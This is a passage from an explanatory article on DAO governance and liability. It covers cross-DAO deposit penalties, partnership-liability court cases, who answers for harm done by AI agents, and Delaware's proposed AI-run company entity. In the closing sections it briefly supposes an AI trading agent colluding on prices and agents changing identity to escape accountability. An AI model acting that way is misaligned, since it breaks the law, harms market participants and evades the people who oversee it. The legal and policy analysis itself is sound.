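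Of these measures, spending limits and waiting periods look like the best ones to start with, because a contract can enforce them without knowing who controls a wallet. Vote caps, reputations and disclosure all depend on identity, so they will be easy to evade until DAOs can establish it more reliably.

### Where one DAO's rules end

A smart contract can control only the money and votes that pass through it. Alder's contracts can reject a vote in Alder or keep a deposit held there, but they can't fine a delegate's account in Birch or change how Cedar's members vote. If Alder expels a delegate, the delegate still has its 3 million votes in Birch.

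Alder can attach conditions to participation, such as counting Cedar's 8 million votes only if Cedar publishes the results of its internal vote. Cedar might accept this to keep its influence, or it might sell its ALD and invest in a DAO with looser rules. Strict rules could therefore drive investors away from Alder and move the problem to other DAOs.

Shared enforcement would be much stronger. Suppose a corrupt scheme earns a delegate $30,000 in each of three DAOs, and each DAO holds a $50,000 deposit and has a 40% chance of detecting the scheme. If each DAO can take only its own deposit, the delegate's expected loss is $20,000 per DAO, which is less than the $30,000 gain. If the delegate instead loses all three deposits when any one DAO detects the scheme, and the DAOs' chances of detection are independent, the chance of losing them is 78%. The expected loss is then about $118,000, which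 exceeds the total gain of $90,000.

The same arrangement makes mistakes more expensive, because one false accusation would cost an honest delegate $150,000. A DAO could also abuse it to punish a delegate who favoured a competitor. Requiring two of the three DAOs to agree on a penalty would reduce both risks, but it would also lower the chance of punishing the corrupt delegate to 35%, making the scheme profitable again.

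### Who is liable

People who lose money when a DAO's own rules fail may go to court, but they first need somebody to sue. A DAO without a legal entity may count as a general partnership, in which each partner can owe the full debt. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), a federal judge in California allowed a claim to proceed on this theory. The judge found it plausible that three investment firms were partners because of their alleged role in running the DAO, but dismissed the claim against a fourth firm. The judge was ruling on allegations before trial and did not decide whether the three firms had to pay.

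A regulator that sues a DAO itself can win quickly but still not know whether anyone will pay. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission won a default judgment against Ooki DAO in 2023, after nobody appeared in court to defend it.

Partnership liability gives token holders a reason to avoid governance, which works against efforts to raise turnout. It is also unclear whether a holder who lets an agent vote automatically is taking part in running the DAO. Many DAOs have created a legal entity to reduce these risks. Uniswap's entity, for example, can sign contracts for the DAO, and people can bring claims against it.

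An AI agent generally has no legal identity or property, so a claim has to target a person or organisation behind it, such as the company that trained the model, the operator who wrote the agent's instructions or the DAO that gave it authority. Responsibility is hard to divide if the harm came from several agents that each followed reasonable instructions. The operator seems the most natural target when it could have limited the agent's powers and didn't, but a DAO that voted to remove such limits would share the blame.

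Delaware is considering a different approach, a legal entity called an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) whose daily business an AI agent could run. According to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, such a company could own property, take on obligations, and sue or be sued in its own name. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported that a subcommittee was working on a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial with relaxed rules, for AI agents in corporate governance. Draft legislation followed in June (Spotlight Delaware, 2026). Nay, the chief executive of Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, then argued for it in a commentary (2026).

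TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) gives the plan's main terms. The trial would last 30 months, and an AIC could pursue any lawful business except banking. Each AIC would have one member, a person or an entity, who must keep it adequately funded. The member would generally not be liable for the company's debts, except in cases of fraud, wilful lawbreaking, or activities outside the company's stated purpose that the member allowed and knew about or should have known about.

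Supporters argue that a legal identity would make an agent's actions traceable and give injured people someone to sue. This would help with the problem of agents changing identity. However, the liability shield limits the penalty to whatever the company owns. If an AIC holds $100,000 and could gain $50,000 from an illegal act with a 10% chance of detection, a penalty that took everything it owned would cost it only $10,000 on average. It would need to hold at least $500,000 for the penalty to deter it. Deterrence therefore depends largely on how the law defines "adequately funded" and whether anyone checks that companies meet that standard.

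Since the member can be an entity, a DAO with a legal entity might be able to own an AIC and use it to run a risky trading agent. The DAO would keep the profits, while people harmed by the agent could usually claim only the AIC's assets. The exceptions might not help them if the agent colluded on prices in its ordinary business without the DAO's knowledge.

Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the shield excessively generous, according to TechSpot. Delaware has a financial interest in the plan, because corporate taxes and fees provide about a third of its revenue. On 26 October 2026, James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked the governor for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement. He warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives. The bill was expected to reach Delaware's legislature in 2027.
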